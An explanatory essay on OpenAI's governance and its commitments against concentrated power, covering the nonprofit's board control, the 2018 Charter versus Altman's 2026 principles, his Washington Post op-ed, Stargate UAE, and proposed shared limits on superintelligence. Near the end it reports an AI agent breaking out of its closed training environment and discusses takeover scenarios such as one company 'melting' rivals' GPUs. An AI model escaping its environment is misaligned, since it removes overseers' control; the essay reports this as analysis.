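OpenAI's main safeguard is the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Bracy (2026) explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit holds this power through a special class of shares and would keep it even if it sold its 26 percent stake. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

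However, nearly the same people sit on both boards, so most of the nonprofit's directors would have to discipline themselves. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the conversion, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also serve on the company's board by October 2026. They were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

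Robert Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since appeared. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody had resisted. But those requests concerned releases, and the committee's power to stop a dangerous model may not give it any say over who buys a safe one. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff.

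When OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax filings, Tufts professor Alnoor Ebrahim objected that it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reprints the filings, which show that the same edit cut a promise to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. That cut bears more directly on power. However, a tax form isn't a founding document, and Delaware still described the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

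The Charter also promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the chip company that Sutskever had hoped to deal with in 2017. OpenAI signed it about two months after the agreement with California, and Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Their shares show how a few people can gain from decisions they are supposed to make on humanity's behalf, though they don't show that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

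OpenAI had answered such critics in May 2025, before the terms were final. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California that the nonprofit would be able to remove the company's directors "at any time, for any reason." OpenAI argued that running out of money was the greater danger. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta as much as $65 billion. If OpenAI couldn't keep up, it said, AGI might end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" that had no charitable mission. It added that some investors had made their money conditional on a new structure.

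This is Altman's 2015 argument about Google with larger numbers. It has some force, since a lab that cannot afford computers will not influence how anyone uses AGI. But it would justify almost any terms investors asked for, as long as a richer competitor existed. It also assumes that OpenAI's charitable mission makes it safer than the others. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest." If that is right, OpenAI's mission offers less protection than the company claims. But the critics may also have lost less in 2025 than they think, because the old structure did not restrain OpenAI much either.

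### The 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They overlap with the Charter but differ from it on most points about power.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Power | "avoid enabling uses" that "unduly concentrate power" | "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" in a few hands |
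| Who decides | OpenAI, whose "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | "democratic processes," and not only AI labs |
| Competitors | stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
| OpenAI's own growth | "marshal substantial resources" and stay at the cutting edge | buy "huge amounts of compute" and build data centers around the world |
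| Changes to the principles | no procedure | be open about "when, how, and why" they change |

Altman dropped "unduly," so the new promise covers any consolidation of power among the few. But "resist" is weak, because a company can resist something and still let it happen. The Charter's clause, though vague, describes something OpenAI must not do. Altman was clearer than the Charter about whom he feared. He warned of "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence," which would presumably include OpenAI.

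The sentence about democratic processes is new. Like Altman's 2016 idea of a worldwide vote, it includes no procedure or date. Altman also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience," which means limiting users' freedom in order to make society safer. He did not explain who would decide when to do this.

The stop-and-assist clause has no equivalent. Altman expects to work with other labs until they have solved serious problems, and each would presumably then return to its own project. That does less to end a race than the Charter's promise to stop competing, but it may distribute power better because the labs would stay separate.

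OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally replaced the Charter. Altman did not mention it in his principles, and it was still on OpenAI's site in June 2026, introduced as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission." The agreement with California also requires the company to publish it. But OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published on June 3, said that "five core principles" guided the company's work, and it listed Altman's five without mentioning the Charter. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles and no stated rule for resolving conflicts between them. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the stop-and-assist clause.

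The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* raised the main objection to Altman's version. Altman offered a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people everywhere having access to it, but left out a third possibility, many competing providers. If access is all that counts, OpenAI can remain the central provider and still describe itself as decentralizing power.

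In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in *Built for broad benefit*. The analogy supports The Decoder's point better than theirs. A family with electric light was much better off, but it couldn't choose another power company or vote on prices. American states regulated the power companies partly for that reason.

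### Has OpenAI explained "unduly"?

Altman and Pachocki came a little closer to a definition. They rejected power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals," a wider list than Altman had given in April. They also rejected a future in which a few institutions hold "most of the capability and most of the upside." "Most" implies a threshold, but they did not explain how to measure capability or how many institutions would count as a few. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, already make the strongest models, so on some measures a few institutions may already hold most of the capability.

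Dean Ball gives the fullest account in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post for an OpenAI blog first called AI Futures. He argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, bureaucrats and taxpayers. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centers generate the revenue, rulers may no longer need anyone's consent, and people could keep voting without having any power.

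Ball wants a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest." He does not conclude that power should be as dispersed as possible, since a world in which any individual can easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. This standard gives "unduly" a usable meaning. It allows some actors to be stronger than others as long as the others can still check them, and it rules out an oligarchy as well as the single dictator that Sutskever and Brockman had warned about. It also applies to OpenAI, because Ball adds that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. But a note above the post says that the views are Ball's and not necessarily OpenAI's.

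OpenAI does not appear to have publicly cited the power clause as its reason for any decision. The closest it came was in its May 2025 letter to California, where it defended the conversion as a way to keep AGI from being controlled by only a few. When recounting its history in the letter, OpenAI quoted the Charter's mission and its line about being on the cutting edge, but not the power clause.

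The clause would naturally apply to a contract with a very powerful customer. OpenAI has such a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the deal. The answer would show whether OpenAI treats concentrated power as a safety issue. If it does, its directors would have to decide the issue without considering profit.

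## Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian control of AI

The Charter warned against concentrated power without naming anyone who might gain it. In "Who will control the future of AI?", his Washington Post op-ed of July 25, 2024, Altman feared that authoritarian governments such as Russia's and China's might gain that power.

Altman described two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it." In the other, countries or movements with different values use AI "to cement and expand their power." *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as adding, "There is no third option." Altman thought the American lead in AI was "far from guaranteed" because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI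 race would "become the ruler of the world."

If authoritarian governments took the lead in AI, Altman expected them to make foreign companies hand over user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. The day before the op-ed, he told Axios that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). In 2015 he had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, but the American lead he was defending in 2024 was partly Google's.

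### The four proposals

| Proposal | What Altman asked for | How it would keep authoritarian governments behind |
|---|---|---|
| Security | better defenses for AI companies and data centers, developed with the government | hackers could not steal the lead |
| Infrastructure | many more data centers and power plants | American companies could train and run more AI than their rivals |
| Commercial diplomacy | clear rules on exports, foreign investment, and the chips and code that data centers abroad may hold | other countries could build AI with American technology, on American terms |
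| Global norms | an international body for AI | countries would share standards for developing and using it |

Security comes first because a country could spend years building a lead in AI and lose it in one theft. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

Altman suggested two models for the international body, which differ on who would be in charge. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and has Russia and China among its members. The other was ICANN, which manages internet addresses. The US government set up ICANN in 1998 and supervised it until 2016. An AI agency like early ICANN would suit an American-led coalition. One like the IAEA would need China to join, and a system in which rivals accept the same inspections looks a lot like a third option besides democratic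 and authoritarian control.

### Power inside a democracy

Altman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian control of AI leaves out the danger that first concerned OpenAI's founders. An American company could gain control over everyone else while the United States stayed ahead of China. An elected government could also use AI against its own citizens. Three of Altman's four proposals would strengthen American AI companies, the US government or both, and he suggested no new limit on either.

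Some readers already had that worry about OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, the company had appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products."

Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) criticized the op-ed the day it appeared. The group lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules. Its head, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware." Green-Lowe said Altman wanted no immediate regulation, only "investments that will benefit his business" and perhaps an international organization in the distant future. By October the group was attacking Altman personally, in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for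 Power* (2024).

In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Altman was trying to make AI a "national champion," an industry that governments subsidize because national power seems to depend on it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but not about those companies taking it from the people who created it. Altman also left out the power plants' effect on the climate.

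Bade's point explains why Altman would make this argument even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. The best reply to the critics is that nobody outside an authoritarian state can check how it uses a lead in AI. A Chinese state laboratory faces no outside checks comparable to those on OpenAI. Two attorneys general made OpenAI change its restructuring plan, and a lawsuit put its founders' private emails in front of a jury.

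That is a good reason to prefer an American lead, but a poor one for leaving the leaders unregulated, because it relies on the same checks that Green-Lowe wanted Congress to strengthen. The argument also depends on courts and elections that still constrain governments once they no longer need many people to cooperate, which Dean Ball doubted on OpenAI's own blog. And it offers little to people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in the US or China.

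### Led by democracies or decided by the public

In the op-ed, "democratic AI" mostly means AI development led by democratic countries. The term could also mean AI whose rules the public decides. A country can have one without the other. Americans, for example, elect their government but have never voted on what ChatGPT may refuse to do.

A year earlier, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" of AI. "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism," they wrote, but they planned to experiment. Individual users would have a lot of control within those bounds.

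Brockman said at the time that OpenAI was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. Wikipedia is an attractive example, but OpenAI differs from it in a major way because ChatGPT's users can't copy the model. Wikipedia's editors can copy the whole encyclopedia and start again elsewhere if they dislike how its managers behave.

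The three founders explained how inspections would work much more clearly than how voters would be involved. They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. They also suggested that the leading labs might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year. These measures could make AI safer without giving the public any say, since inspectors would presumably answer to governments, including authoritarian ones.

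### A data center in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI soon made a deal that fit uneasily with the idea of AI led by democracies. In May 2025 the company announced Stargate UAE, a data-center project in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and American partners including Oracle and Nvidia. The partners planned one gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the US government supported the project. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies and has no political parties. G42's chairman was the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI nonetheless made the project part of a program to spread "democratic AI" abroad.

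The op-ed contains a defense of American companies helping Gulf states build data centers. These states have money and cheap energy and will build the data centers anyway, and Chinese companies may help if American ones refuse. Under Altman's commercial diplomacy, Washington could attach conditions to chip shipments and withhold the next shipment if the Emirates broke those conditions.

But it would be hard to take back the chips already in Abu Dhabi. Altman had also warned about governments using AI to secure their own power, and Emiratis cannot vote out their government. The project doesn't amount to public control, and whether it fits the op-ed depends on its terms, especially who may use the computers and whether American officials can inspect them.

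### "One company or country"

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on February 19, 2026, Altman said that "centralization of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin," as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reported. He made no exception for the United States, so he was now treating an American monopoly as a danger too. This didn't contradict the op-ed, because a country can lead in AI without being the only one to control it.

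Altman's audience may partly explain why he did not call for an American-led coalition in New Delhi. India wants its own AI, and Altman praised its progress, according to The Tribune's *India's leadership in sovereign AI great to watch*. Such a call would have seemed out of place there. He also told the summit that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centers than outside them. If he is right, the owners of those data centers could control more intellectual capacity than everyone else combined.

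Altman again proposed a body like the IAEA and said the world "urgently" needed regulation. RTHK's *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation* (2026) noted that a year earlier he had warned that overly tight rules could hold the United States back.

By late July the heads of the big AI companies were publishing competing plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a handful of companies and governments from having control. Axios judged that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide."

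In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman argued that people who are terrified of losing control of AI may decide that they need to protect the world, and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." A few companies could then end up in charge because everyone else was frightened. Wheatley (2026), who reported the remarks in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a dig at Amodei.

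The mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's own history is an example of it. In 2016 Sutskever argued that the lab should share less of its science as AI became more dangerous, and OpenAI still doesn't release the weights of its most powerful models. Altman's April principles allow for trading away some liberty, but he hasn't explained how much is too much.

On September 14, Axios reported that Altman had said AI could go very badly if people lost control to AI itself, or if one person, company or country gained enormous power through it. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman worried a powerful AI's owner could "impress their worldview onto everyone else." That risk involves OpenAI more directly than Chinese cyberweapons do, since the company already decides how ChatGPT answers questions about politics and religion.

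Altman said avoiding both dangers meant taking a "narrow middle path." The path is narrow because the obvious remedies conflict. Giving many people very strong AI makes it harder for anyone to dominate but creates more chances for a system to escape control. Restricting it to a few careful labs reduces those chances but makes it easier for someone to dominate.

Altman proposed slowing down without stopping. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases," arguments that a training run is safe, before runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. According to Constantin, Altman asked the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, for shared standards the same month.

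### Three routes for superintelligence

In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the world might govern superintelligence, according to two unnamed people who knew what he had said. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this, and 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, gives more detail.

Altman preferred an international agency like the IAEA. He called another option the "Demis plan," after DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had once imagined an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under this plan, the major labs would merge or release their work through one institution, and cooperating countries would get the models. Musk had feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis in 2017.

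The last route was the "Eliezer plan," named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one company gets AI that can improve itself, grows rich enough to take computing power from everyone else, and "melts everyone else's GPUs." Altman said this was plainly bad and that he mentioned it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to people there. The name is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because, as 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) notes, he used burning GPUs in 2022 to illustrate how much power it would take to stop other developers, and said he wasn't recommending it.

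Altman wanted OpenAI to choose within a year which route to promote, but he said it must not give ground to its competitors until companies or governments agreed on something. This is a serious difficulty for his position, because he rejected domination by one company but kept OpenAI in the race that could lead to it. Both of the other routes need competitors to cooperate, whereas one company can dominate simply by winning.

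Altman might correctly answer that dropping out would only improve someone else's chances of winning, but every other lab can make the same argument.

### Limits on how smart AI can get

On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a way to slow all the leading labs at once. They asked the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can become compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

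The two men wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The two men wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

To measure progress they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). Perplexity shows how well it predicted the words that actually came next:

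perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques use intelligence that a model has already gained by learning to predict text, so perplexity tracks the underlying progress. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors.

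In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for the data and called perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quoted an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who doubted that it was exactly the right number for deciding when to slow down but thought it much better than computing power. Labs keep learning to do more with the same computers, so a limit on computing power would gradually become looser. Another problem with perplexity is that Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people. Perplexity can compare two models on the same text, but a person's skill at guessing the next word is a poor guide to what that person can understand or control.

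Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, commented that the OpenAI proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." He had a point, because Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit, named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for cheating. They had described an inspector in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a joint standards body that could fill the gap, but they disagree about whether it should test models itself. Altman and Brockman also left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without explaining how it would make that decision.

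Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI labs was wishing somebody would slow AI down. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, with no agreement from anyone else. But OpenAI had also paused on its own in September, when it halted work on its strongest models for a time after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost." That disadvantage is the best argument for shared rules, because a lab that keeps slowing down alone may eventually have no influence over the labs that don't.

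Shared limits are in tension with the OpenAI essay's praise for competition as a check on concentrated power. Competitors who agree on how good their products may become are restraining competition, and only the companies already in front might be able to afford strict safeguards. But a limit would also let slower labs catch up with the leader, which could produce something like the founders' early hope of many AIs of about the same strength. Their owners would still be unequal, because if two companies reached the limit, one with ten times as many computers could run ten times as many copies.
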